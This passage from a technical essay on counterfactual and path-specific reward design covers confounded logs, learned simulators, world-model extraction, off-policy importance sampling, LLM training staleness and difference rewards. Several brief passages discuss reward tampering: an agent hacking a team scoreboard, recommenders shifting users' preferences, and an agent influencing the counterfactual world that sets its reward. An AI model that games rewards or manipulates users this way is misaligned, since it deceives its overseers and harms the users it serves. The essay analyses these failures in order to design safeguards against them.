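A model can also fit its data perfectly and still mispredict the effects of actions. Suppose that half of a site's readers are following an election. The old recommender had access to readers' searches, but the log does not include those searches. It showed politics articles to 90% of the followers and 10% of the other readers. A week later, 80% of the followers and 20% of the others prefer politics, regardless of what the site showed them.

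In the log, 74% of readers who saw politics articles prefer politics, compared with 26% of readers who did not. A model fitted to this log will attribute the difference to the articles, although their true effect is zero. It will also predict that 26% of readers would prefer politics under a default policy that never shows politics articles, but the correct figure is 50%. More data of the same kind will only make the wrong estimate more precise. Statisticians call the readers' interest in the election a *confounder*, because it affects both the action and the outcome.

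*Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses a related problem in sequence models, such as large language models, which predict the next item in a series. A designer can turn one into an agent by carrying out the actions it predicts. Suppose such a model happens to show politics to a reader. If it processes this action like any other logged event, it will raise its estimate of the probability that the reader is following the election, because the old recommender rarely showed politics to anyone else. But the model chose the action itself, so the action contains no information about the reader. The paper calls these errors *delusions*. The solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, so that only their effects count as evidence, but this requires a causal model. The problem does not arise if there are no hidden confounders, and according to the paper, many practical domains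 should be largely unaffected.

Designers can avoid the problem by logging all of the old system's inputs or by randomising some of its actions. If the site had chosen articles by coin toss, about 50% of readers in each group would have preferred politics. Designers can also create the problem by building a partial model that leaves out features the old system responded to.

### What learned simulators have achieved

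An early safety application was ReQueST, a method from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). It uses a model of the environment to generate imagined behaviour, which a person rates, and the ratings train a reward model. The person can judge dangerous behaviour before any agent carries it out. In simulated experiments on handwritten digits, a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game, ReQueST needed fewer ratings than the methods it was compared with and exposed reward hacking before deployment. The experiments also showed a trade-off between realistic and informative examples, and the best balance varied by task. Unusual imagined situations can reveal more about what the person wants, but the simulator is least reliable in them.

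Dreamer 4 shows how far simulators of visual environments had come by 2025. Its world model has 2 billion parameters and learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips. They tested the simulator by having a person try to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulator tested. With the player's actions recorded for only 100 hours of the data, the model achieved 85% to 100% of the benefit of having them for all 2,541, depending on the measure.

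The agent trained inside this simulator then played the real game. In hour-long games, it made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time, an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond. No earlier agent had learned to find one from recorded play alone.

The simulated world is consistent only over the model's context of 9.6 seconds (192 frames), which is less than 1% of the time a person needs to find a diamond. Items in the player's inventory sometimes become unclear or change on their own. A game is still playable with these errors, but they invalidate a counterfactual reward if the inventory is the delicate state, because any change in it should come from the default policy and not the simulator. The model is also slow, generating 21 frames per second on one H100, a high-end graphics processor,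 so simulating a 20-minute game takes about 19 minutes.

For websites and software tools, researchers use language models as simulators. DreamGym, from *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), uses step-by-step reasoning to predict how a website or program would respond to an agent's action. It draws on a store of past interactions, which initially contains real ones. On WebArena, a set of web tasks poorly suited to ordinary reinforcement learning, agents trained with DreamGym beat every alternative tested by more than 30%. In settings where ordinary training works but takes a lot of resources, agents that used only simulated interactions matched those trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) lists more recent systems, including WebWorld, a large simulator for training web agents, and Agent World Model, which generates synthetic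 environments.

These results measure how well an agent performs after training or how realistic the simulation looks, and we can't convert either measure into e. A simulator can have many errors and still teach useful skills, because the designer can test the trained agent in the real environment and discard it if it fails. A counterfactual reward instead uses the simulator as a measuring instrument. The designer can compare the simulator's predictions with real runs of the default policy, where such runs are possible, but can't check what would have happened to a particular user on a particular day. The evidence so far suggests that learned simulators are good enough for training agents, but it doesn't show that they can measure a change in someone's preferences over months.

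### Does a capable agent already contain the model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that designers could extract an accurate predictive model from any sufficiently capable agent. They name path-specific objectives among the safety proposals that require such a model. If they are right, designers using these objectives would not need to build a simulator separately.

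Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and with fixed probabilities. The agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, where a step might be "reach this state" or "take this action next". For each goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent can then estimate the probability P of any transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

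√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof gives a procedure for estimating transition probabilities from the agent's choices. To learn how often action *a* in state s leads to state s′, the designer offers the agent a choice of two goals. Both involve trying *a* in s n times, but one succeeds if s′ follows at most k times and the other if it follows more than k times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is pursuing. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so as k increases, it switches from the second goal to the first near the number of times s′ typically follows. If it switches at about k = 30 when n = 100, the probability is about 0.3.

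This is a real result about what capable agents must know, and it doesn't depend on how they were built or trained. But the accuracy it guarantees is low. For P = 0.5, an error of 0.001 requires an agent that is competent at goals with about 500,000 steps. The guarantee improves for agents that are nearly perfect. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a different bound:

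1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With a perfect agent, this reaches 0.001 at a depth of only 499, but with a failure rate of 1%, it never falls below about 0.0026 at P = 0.5, no matter how long the goals are.

Richens and colleagues tested extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents planned with a model learned from random exploration, and the extraction procedure used only their choices. Increasing the exploration from 500 steps to 10,000 cut the average error from 0.155 to 0.031, whereas increasing the goal depth from 50 to 600 cut it only from 0.034 to 0.031. So accuracy depended mainly on the agent's own data, and extraction did not remove the need for it. Even if e were only 0.031, the tighter limit over 100 steps would be 69.

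Extracting the model also takes many queries. An environment of this size has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Testing every k up to 600 for each combination could take 1.2 million queries, although a binary search would reduce this to about 20,000. A user described by just 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states, so a designer could extract only selected parts of the model.

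Lu and colleagues doubt that any realistic agent meets the theorem's conditions everywhere. They prove that for a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions by a fixed rule from the current state, any guarantee of uniform competence will fail for some sufficiently long goal. They propose certifying individual transitions instead. In a maze, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but often got stuck when they were at uncertified ones. However, certifying a transition requires its true probability or a good estimate of it, which is what the designer wanted to extract. They also show that where the agent performs badly, incorrect models can explain its behaviour too.

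*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, but the extension requires the agent to be competent at goals defined by the hidden states. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A recommender might therefore be excellent at getting clicks without an accurate model of its users' beliefs.

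The designer wants the model in order to train an agent safely, but extraction requires an agent that is already highly capable. The model would have to come from another agent, which somebody would have to train without the model. A myopic agent may not supply it either, because Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every one-step goal and reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. An agent trained myopically with foresighted approval may still learn a model from the overseer's judgements, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

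Even perfect transition probabilities would not be enough to compute every counterfactual reward, because they may not show which of two variables at the same time step causes the other. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), proves that if an agent continues to perform well after known changes to any variable in its environment, its policy encodes an approximate causal model, which is exact if the agent is optimal. The proof excludes tasks in which the agent's action affects the environment, which include every case of tampering, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them. The causal model can be used to predict the effects of interventions, but it does not specify how chance events in one world correspond to those in another. In the earlier coin example, even perfect transition probabilities and an exact causal model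 of this kind could leave the path-specific value of the agent's action undetermined.

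## How much logged data does off-policy estimation need?

Designers may not need a simulator if they already have records of an agent's behaviour. Suppose a news site has logs from its old recommender and wants to know what reward its default policy would have earned. If the designer gives more weight to logged episodes that resemble what the default policy would have done, and less to the others, the weighted average can equal the default policy's expected return. This is *off-policy estimation*, which uses data from one policy to estimate how another would perform. It gives averages over users, so it can't identify the path-specific effects that depend on pairing two worlds.

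### The importance-sampling estimator

The *importance weight* of an action is its probability under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the policy that produced the log. If the default policy would show an article 90% of the time and the old recommender showed it 50% of the time, the weight is 1.8. The weight of a whole episode is the product of the weights at its H steps:

w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_H

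The importance-sampling estimate is the average of w × G over the logged episodes, where G is an episode's return. It is unbiased, for the following reason:

1. The probability of an episode under the logging policy is the policy's probability for each action, multiplied by the environment's probability for each state and reward.
2. Under the policy of interest, the action probabilities are different but the environment's probabilities are the same.
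3. In the ratio of the two, the environment's probabilities cancel and leave w. An episode's probability under the policy of interest is therefore w times its probability under the logging policy.
4. The expected value of w × G in the log is the sum, over all possible episodes, of logging probability × w × G. By step 3, this equals the expected return of the policy of interest.

Because of the cancellation, the designer only needs to know how likely each policy was to choose each article, not how users respond to it. The method uses no world model, so model errors can't build up, but it can require an enormous amount of data.

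### Why the variance grows exponentially

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at every step. The logging policy chooses each 50% of the time, and the policy of interest chooses the first action 90% of the time. Each step's weight is then 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64. Because the choices are independent, the mean squared weight of an episode with H steps is 1.64^H.

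The *effective sample size* is the number of logged episodes divided by the mean squared weight. It is roughly the number of episodes from the policy of interest that would give an equally accurate estimate.

| Steps | Mean squared weight | Effective size of a million logged episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 610,000 |
| 10 | 141 | 7,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 50 |
| 30 | 2.8 million | Less than 1 |
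| 50 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00002 |

Doubling the size of the log extends the usable horizon by only 1.4 steps.

At 50 steps, the policy of interest typically takes the first action about 45 times. Choosing by coin toss produces 45 or more in only about one episode out of 475 million, so a log of a million episodes almost certainly contains no such episode. If every episode earned a return of 1, the correct estimate would be 1, but more than half of such logs would give an estimate of about 0.1 or less. A few logs would give estimates that are much too high, which makes the average over all possible logs correct.

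Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that this happens in general. As episodes get longer, the weight of a logged episode shrinks exponentially towards zero, even though its mean stays at 1. In the example, it shrinks by a typical factor of 0.6 per step, to about 10⁻¹¹ after 50 steps. They also show that the variance grows at least exponentially with the horizon for sufficiently long episodes, provided that the logging process settles into stable long-run behaviour and each step's weight stays between fixed positive limits. The rate depends on the KL divergence between the two policies.

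Reweighting is therefore much more practical for small changes to an existing policy. If the policy of interest chose 55/45 instead of 90/10, the mean squared weight would be 1.01 per step, and a million 50-step episodes would have an effective sample size of about 608,000. But a default policy may be very different from the one that produced the log. If it always shows the newest of ten articles, and the old recommender picked among the ten at random, only one logged episode in ten billion would match its choices for ten steps.

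### What the remedies give up

A reward can't depend on later actions, so *per-decision* importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the weights up to that step. The estimate is still unbiased, and a reward at step 10 has a mean squared weight of 141 even in a 50-step episode. Weighted rewards near the end are as noisy as before.

*State-distribution* weights, which Liu and colleagues call stationary importance sampling, avoid the long product. Each weight is the ratio of how often the two policies would be in a given state and take a given action at a given step. In the two-action example, if earlier actions don't affect the current state, this ratio is always 1.8 or 0.2, and its mean square is 1.64 however long the episode lasts.

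One might expect each refinement to reduce the variance, but Liu and colleagues found that this is not guaranteed. They constructed three two-step problems with evenly random logs and calculated the exact variance of each estimator, using the true ratios:

| Problem | Whole-episode weights | Per-decision weights | State-distribution weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.2448 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5424 | 0.4528 | 0.52 |
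| C | 0.2304 | 0.2688 | 0.32 |

To see how this can happen, suppose every episode earns 1 at the first step and loses 1 at the second. The return is always 0, so whole-episode weighting gives exactly 0. Per-decision weighting multiplies the gain and the loss by different numbers, so they don't cancel.

At long horizons, the refinements can make an exponential difference to the variance. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance with state-distribution weights grows only with H² if the state distributions meet a smoothness condition and the ratios between the two policies' long-run state frequencies and between their action probabilities are bounded. With per-decision weights, the variance still grows exponentially if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1 and expected rewards don't shrink too quickly. The variance with per-decision weights grows with H² if the largest possible action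 weight times γ is at most 1. In the two-action example, this would require γ below 0.56, so a reward five steps away would count for about 5% of its value.

The variance's growth with H² is mild, because the return can also grow with H. In one of their examples, the first choice determines whether every step gives a reward of 1 or none does. The variance is H², but the error as a fraction of the return is the same at any horizon.

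State-distribution weights require the designer to estimate the ratios, and errors in those estimates can bias the result. The log must also contain the full state. If the relevant state includes everything that has happened so far, the ratio equals the product of all the weights up to that step, so using it offers no advantage.

*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022) suggests leaving out the weights for states where the choice of action hardly matters. If only 10 of the 50 choices in the example affected the return, leaving out the other 40 weights would reduce the mean squared weight from 5.5 × 10¹⁰ to 141. The resulting bias equals the covariance between the omitted weights and the rest of the estimate, so the method depends on identifying the unimportant states correctly. It consistently reduced variance and improved accuracy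 in experiments in four domains.

#### Combining weights with a model

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct it. For a single step, it averages

predicted value of the policy + w × (observed reward − predicted reward)

Suppose the two actions earn 0.6 and 0.2 on average, so the 90/10 policy is worth 0.56. A model that predicts 0.5 and 0.2 would value it at 0.47. The first action makes up half the log and has a weight of 1.8 and an average prediction error of 0.1, so the correction is 0.09, which brings the estimate to 0.56. If the model were right and the weights wrong, the prediction errors would average zero and the estimate would still be right. If both are wrong, the estimate is biased. For example, using this model and wrongly assuming that the first action makes up 60% of the log would give 0.545.

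For longer episodes, the designer works backwards from the last step and applies the same correction at each step. The product of the weights still multiplies the model's prediction errors, including those due to chance events that no model could predict. In the two-action example, a model that reduced the variance by a factor of 100 would allow only about nine more steps.

#### Accepting some bias

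*Self-normalised* estimators divide by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of episodes. The estimate always stays within the range of the observed returns, and it is exact if every episode has the same return. It is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows. According to Bossens and Thomas, the estimate's variance is still exponential in the horizon. In a log of a million 50-step episodes, the estimate mostly reflects the few that happened to be closest to the policy of interest.

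*Clipping*, or truncation, replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit. With a limit of 10 on the weights of ten-step episodes, the mean squared weight in the example falls from 141 to about 2, and the average weight falls from 1 to 0.37. Clipping biases the estimate because it reduces the influence of the episodes that most resemble the behavior of the policy of interest, and this bias doesn't shrink as the log grows.

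### What more data cannot fix

All these estimators require *coverage*. With action weights, the logging policy must have some chance of taking every action that the policy of interest might take in the states it reaches. Suppose the logging policy always takes the first action, and the policy of interest takes the second 10% of the time. Every logged action then has a weight of 0.9, so every 50-step episode has a weight of about 0.005, whereas the expected weight with coverage is 1. The estimate leaves out nearly all the episodes the policy of interest would produce. An average weight far below 1 can signal missing coverage, but high variance can also cause it.

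Even with coverage, every estimator needs exponentially large amounts of data on some problems. For example, an episode might consist of 50 yes-or-no choices, where one particular sequence may earn a reward of 1 and all others earn nothing. A random logging policy produces that sequence about once in 10¹⁵ episodes. A much smaller log will almost certainly not contain it, and so can't show whether the reward exists. But a policy that always follows the sequence has a value of 1 if the reward exists and 0 if it doesn't.

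Off-policy estimation needs much less data when the log covers all the relevant states well and there are few enough states to count visits to each. Bossens and Thomas cite a lower bound on the mean squared error here that is proportional to H²/n, where H is the number of steps per episode and n is the number of episodes. Ignoring constants, a typical error of 0.1 over 50 steps would take about 250,000 episodes.

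Hidden confounding is a separate problem. In the earlier election example, the log left out the searches that the old recommender used to identify readers who were following the election. Half of all readers saw politics, so a designer would give each reader who did not see it a weight of 2. For a default policy that never shows politics, the weighted estimate is 26%, the same as the fitted model's, but the correct figure is 50%. A doubly robust estimator would also give 26%, because the weighted data show no error in the fitted model for it to correct.

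The designer could fix this if the recommender had recorded the probability it used for each decision. Election followers had a 10% chance of not seeing politics, so those who did not see it would have a weight of 10. Other readers had a 90% chance, so their weight would be about 1.1. With these weights, the estimate would be 50%, and the designer would not need the searches. Recording the probabilities takes little work at the time, but the designer can't reconstruct them later without the missing inputs.

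### Estimating one causal path

Medical researchers have adapted these methods to path-specific effects. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) introduces methods for choosing the action that maximises such an effect, given a person's characteristics. *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser, 2018) derives several ways to learn such policies from data collected over time. In its example, a doctor wants to maximise a drug's chemical effect, but patients also differ in how reliably they take it. A drug might do well in the records only because patients are more willing to take it. Patients' reliability plays the same role as delicate state does for an agent.

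For a single decision, we can estimate the average reward from action *a*, with the delicate state Z as it would have been under the default action ā, using three models. One gives the logging policy's action probabilities, one predicts Z from the action, and one predicts the reward from the action and Z. All three can also use whatever the log contains about the user beforehand. The estimate has three parts:

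1. Predict Z under ā, and average the predicted reward for *a* over those values.
2. In records where the logging policy took ā, compare the predicted reward for *a* at the observed Z with the prediction from step 1. Weight the differences by one over the logged probability of ā, and add their average over the whole log.
3. In records where the logging policy took *a*, compare the observed reward with the predicted one. Weight the differences by one over the logged probability of *a*, times the probability of the observed Z under ā divided by its probability under *a*. Add the average of these too.

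This estimator is *multiply robust*, meaning that the estimate still approaches the right answer as the log grows if any one of the three models is wrong. If the reward model is wrong, step 3 corrects it. If the model of Z is wrong, step 2 corrects it, and the faulty weights in step 3 do no harm because the reward errors average to zero. If the action probabilities are wrong, the corrections in both steps average to zero. The guarantee does not hold if two models are wrong.

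The extra ratio in step 3 makes the estimate least reliable for the actions that manipulate users most. Suppose half of users would prefer politics under ā. The ratio's mean square is 1.04 if *a* raises this share to 60%, and 2.78 if *a* raises it to 90%. If *a* makes everybody prefer politics, coverage fails because the log contains no one who saw *a* and kept other tastes.

Confounding is also harder to remove. Randomising the articles ensures that no hidden factor affects both the choice of article and the outcome, but a factor such as free time could still affect both a user's tastes and their visits. The log would have to include every such common cause. With more than one decision, each step requires further models and weights, and even then a recanting witness may make the effect unidentifiable.

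### Language models

For a language model, every token (a word or part of a word) is an action, so one response can have a horizon of thousands of steps. The state is all the text so far, so state-distribution weights offer no advantage over multiplying the token weights together.

Developers need off-policy corrections because the training text rarely comes from exactly the model being trained. A system typically generates a large batch of responses and then updates the model several times, so the later updates use text from an older version. Even when both run the same model, the software that generates text also calculates slightly different probabilities from the software used for training. These differences are usually small, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which one program gave a probability of 1 and the other 0.

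In *VESPO*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the variance of a whole response's weight grows exponentially with its length. Suppose the weights of individual tokens typically differ from 1 by about 3%, which gives a mean square of 1.001. If the tokens are independent, the response's mean squared weight is 2.7 at 1,000 tokens and nearly 9 million at 16,000.

#### Weights for tokens or whole responses

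Many systems therefore weight each token separately. GRPO, a widely used training method, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by that token's weight. It ignores the contribution if the weight has already moved too far in the direction of the update, usually below 0.8 or above 1.2. This keeps the variance manageable but does not correct for changes in the probability of the text before or after the token. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, find that the uncorrected weight of the preceding text accounts for most of the bias they can predict.

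Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does. Their method, GSPO, therefore gives each response a single weight, the geometric mean of its token weights. This mean stays close to 1, and GSPO clips it to between 0.9997 and 1.0004. GSPO discarded about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO but trained more efficiently.

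GSPO's weight, however, can differ greatly from the true importance weight. If every token has a weight of 1.001, the true weight is 2.7 for a 1,000-token response and about 22,000 for a 10,000-token response, but GSPO assigns 1.001 to both. Shen and colleagues start from the true weight W and smoothly reduce extreme values. For responses that did better than average, they use W² × e^(3(1 − W)). A response that the current model is ten times as likely to produce as the old model has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ under this formula, whereas the unbiased weight is 10.

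*Truncated importance sampling* caps each token's weight. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) uses a cap of 2, as do Li and colleagues. According to *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, truncation stabilises training even when the generating software uses much lower numerical precision. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a variant with a token-dependent cap bounds the mean squared weight but introduces a bias that depends on how much weight the cap removes.

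#### How old can the data be?

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, trained six models on responses that were at least 256 updates old. With GRPO, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 2.6 to 10.6 percentage points lower than with fresh data. Without clipping, training initially went much better, sometimes as well as with fresh data, but then collapsed. Clipping had been discarding many of the tokens where the model was most uncertain, such as "thus" or "verify" at a turning point in the reasoning. These tokens were informative but also had the most extreme importance weights.

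Their own method, M2PO, discards the tokens with the most extreme weights until the average squared logarithm of the remaining weights is at most 0.04. M2PO trained on stale data did better than GRPO trained on fresh data for five of the six models and was half a point behind on the sixth. On the largest model, M2PO discarded 0.06% of tokens, compared with 1.22% for GRPO on the same stale data.

Other studies have found failures with much fresher data. Shen and colleagues split each batch into between 4 and 64 successive updates and measured average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

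| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.8% | 56.1% | 66.4% |
| 16 | 47.7% | 55.1% | 63.9% |
| 64 | 44.7% | 45.8% | 58.5% |

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) also reports lower accuracy for every algorithm tested when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16.

The number of updates is a poor measure of staleness on its own, because it doesn't measure how far the model has moved. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. In two small Llama models, training was stable when the product of the two was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, for example, training was stable with a refresh every 16 updates but collapsed with one every 32. Lower learning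 rates also delayed collapse in unstable runs, from 32 updates to as many as 320, and rewards could improve before the collapse.

Li and colleagues propose monitoring the effective sample size directly and refreshing the generating model once it falls below half the batch. They trained small models for 40 steps on an arithmetic puzzle without refreshing the generating model. With truncated weights, a 1.7-billion-parameter model began to diverge from normal training at step 11, when the effective sample size of its token weights fell below that threshold. It is not yet known whether the same threshold works for larger models and longer runs.

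These experiments show that models can learn from stale data, but not that we can use the data to estimate a policy's value. If the logarithms of the weights were independent and normally distributed, the mean squared weight of a 1,000-token response at M2PO's limit of 0.04 would be about 10¹⁷. Training can still succeed because an update only has to improve the model, and we can later use newer responses to check whether it did.

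#### Clipping a counterfactual estimate

No later batch comes from the hypothetical world, so a counterfactual estimate gets no such check. Suppose a recommender makes ten recommendations, and users keep their original opinions only if at least nine of the articles are neutral. A default policy that picks neutral articles 90% of the time would leave 74% of users unchanged. The old recommender picked neutral articles half the time, which left 1% unchanged. If the designer clips the episode weights at 10 and then self-normalises, the estimate for the default policy is 29% instead of 74%. The clipped estimate describes a population much more like the one the old recommender had already influenced.

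The clipped estimate also depends on which policy produced the log. Suppose the next version of the recommender picks neutral articles only 40% of the time, and the designer repeats the calculation with its log. The default policy hasn't changed, so the right answer is still 74%, but the clipped estimate falls to 9%. Ordinary importance sampling, without clipping, would average 74% with either log, although the mean squared weight would rise from 141 to about 1,260.

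An agent that produces its own logs could therefore influence the hypothetical world that determines its reward. Using a fixed log from an older system would remove that influence, but the estimate would still be biased towards the older system's effects on users.

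## How many simulated runs does it take to compare two actions?

A designer with a simulator can run the default policy as often as computing resources allow, instead of reweighting old logs. A counterfactual reward is often the return with the agent's action minus the return with the default. Both returns depend on chance, so the difference between one run of each may mostly reflect luck. The amount of computation needed depends on how many runs it takes to distinguish the action's effect from chance.

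### The variance of a difference

Let X be the return from a run with the action and Y the return from a run with the default. Then

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2Cov(X, Y)

The covariance is positive if runs that go well in one world tend to go well in the other. If both returns have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the right-hand side is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Averaging over n separate pairs divides this variance by n, so the standard error of the average difference is

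√(2σ²(1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose the true difference is Δ and the designer wants a standard error of half that, which would give the wrong sign about 2% of the time. Setting the expression equal to Δ/2 and solving for n gives

n = 8σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ²

With a standard deviation of 1 and a true effect of 0.05, comparing two actions takes 3,200 pairs of runs if the runs in each pair are independent, but only 160 if their correlation is 0.95.

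| True effect | Pairs needed, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.57 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 86 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 3,200 | 1,376 | 160 |
| 0.01 | 80,000 | 34,400 | 4,000 |

Designers usually get a positive correlation by running both worlds with the same random numbers, a technique called *common random numbers*. If a simulated user is busy on Tuesday in one run, the same user is busy on Tuesday in the other, and the effect on the difference in returns largely cancels. Giving both runs the same seed may not be enough, because if the action causes the program to draw one extra random number, every later number serves a different purpose in the two runs. Designers can avoid this by tying each number to a particular event, such as "user 12, Tuesday, busy or not". Sharing numbers can also make the correlation negative, if the numbers that raise the return in one world lower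 it in the other. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the number of pairs needed from 3,200 to 4,800.

These figures are the number of pairs needed to be confident about one action in one situation. Training can use far fewer pairs per action, even just one, because unbiased errors average out over many updates.

### When the pairing changes the answer

The average of X − Y is the average of X minus the average of Y, and each average depends on only one world. The way a designer pairs the runs therefore affects the noise but not the average difference.

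Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used this fact in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* to compare language models, which generate text partly at random. Giving two models the same random numbers requires no extra computation and leaves the expected difference in their test scores unchanged. For two small Llama models answering computer science questions, estimating this difference to the same accuracy took 40% fewer samples with shared random numbers. The reduction was 75% for very similar models, but there was none for very different models, whose scores were uncorrelated.

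The same paper shows how pairing can matter when the quantity is not a difference of averages. Three models answer two questions, and their chances of giving the preferred answer are as follows:

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average | Win rate, independent runs | Win rate, shared random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
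| C | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

The win rate is how often a model's answer beats another model's answer to the same question. Model A ranks last when the models are run independently and first when they share random numbers. More samples would not resolve this disagreement, because a win depends on which answers are paired, and the two procedures pair them differently.

A nested counterfactual has the same problem because its definition includes the pairing, as in the earlier coin example. A designer who shared random numbers only to save computing time would unknowingly choose between possible answers.

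Designers can separate the two uses of pairing. They can first choose how to pair the delicate state with the rest of the world, and defend that assumption. Then, when they compare two actions, they can simulate both with the same delicate state and the same random numbers. Because the comparison is between two averages, this sharing reduces noise without changing the expected result.

### Difference rewards in teams

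Researchers on multi-agent learning met the noise problem early, because an agent can learn little about its own contribution from a reward shared by the whole team. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) defines the "wonderful life utility", roughly the difference between the team's reward and what it would be if the agent "had never existed". Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), added the "aristocrat utility", which instead compares the agent's action with its average action. Both are now called *difference rewards*.

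Suppose the team's reward is the sum of 100 agents' contributions, which vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The total has a standard deviation of 10, and detecting an effect of 0.05 from it would take 320,000 independent pairs of runs. If we subtract the team's reward in a counterfactual world where the other 99 agents do the same thing, their contributions cancel and the number of pairs falls to 3,200. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* argues more generally that such difference rewards improve the signal-to-noise ratio.

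Each agent needs its own hypothetical world, so a team of ten requires ten extra simulations for every joint decision. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid this with a method called COMA. During training, a single network, the critic, learns to predict the team's return Q from the full state and everyone's actions. Each agent's training signal is

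Q(actual actions) − average of Q over this agent's possible actions, with the others' actions fixed

The average weights each action by the agent's probability of choosing it. One pass through the critic gives predictions for all of an agent's actions, so COMA needs no extra simulation or hand-picked default action.

Subtracting the average does not change the expected update. A policy gradient multiplies the training signal by the change in the log-probability of the chosen action. Because the average is the same whichever action the agent chose, its expected contribution is the average times the total change in the action probabilities, which is zero because probabilities sum to 1. An error in the subtracted term therefore adds only noise, whereas an error in the predicted return for the actual actions can bias training.

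Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with 35 training runs per method. COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of games in four scenarios, compared with 83%, 71%, 76% and 39% for a version with the same kind of critic but an ordinary baseline.

None of these methods removes an incentive to tamper. The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's chosen action, so any action that raises the team's reward raises the difference by the same amount. This helps teamwork because each agent keeps the team's goal. But an agent that could inflate the team's score by hacking the scoreboard would also raise its own difference reward. A path-specific objective would prevent this, while the subtraction only makes the estimate less noisy.

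### Restarting a language model

Language models make it unusually easy to return to an earlier point, because a designer can feed in the text up to that point and let the model continue again. VinePPO, from Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), uses this to judge each step of a mathematical solution. By default, it generates nine continuations from each intermediate state. A step's credit is the change in the share of continuations that reach the right answer, from before the step to after it.

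If the success rate is near 50%, nine continuations on each side give the difference a standard error of 0.24, which is too large to judge most steps individually. VinePPO still beat PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a second network to predict success. For most of training, PPO's network was close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Each round of VinePPO took up to twice as long as a round of PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model, and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO needed fewer rounds, and matched PPO's best accuracy in two-thirds and one-third of the total time, respectively. Using nine continuations was also faster overall than using one or three.

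Where to restart also matters. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model that identified its own faulty step and restarted there learned better than one that restarted at random steps.

#### Sharing the luck

VinePPO samples its continuations independently. Designers can instead give both runs the same random noise by choosing tokens with the Gumbel-max model. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save this noise and reuse it after changing part of the text, which takes little extra memory. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) sample noise that is consistent with text the model has already produced, so they can construct a counterfactual version even if nobody saved the original noise.

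*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this coupling always raises the counterfactual probability of the token that was actually chosen. This is harmless when estimating a difference of averages but would affect a nested counterfactual.

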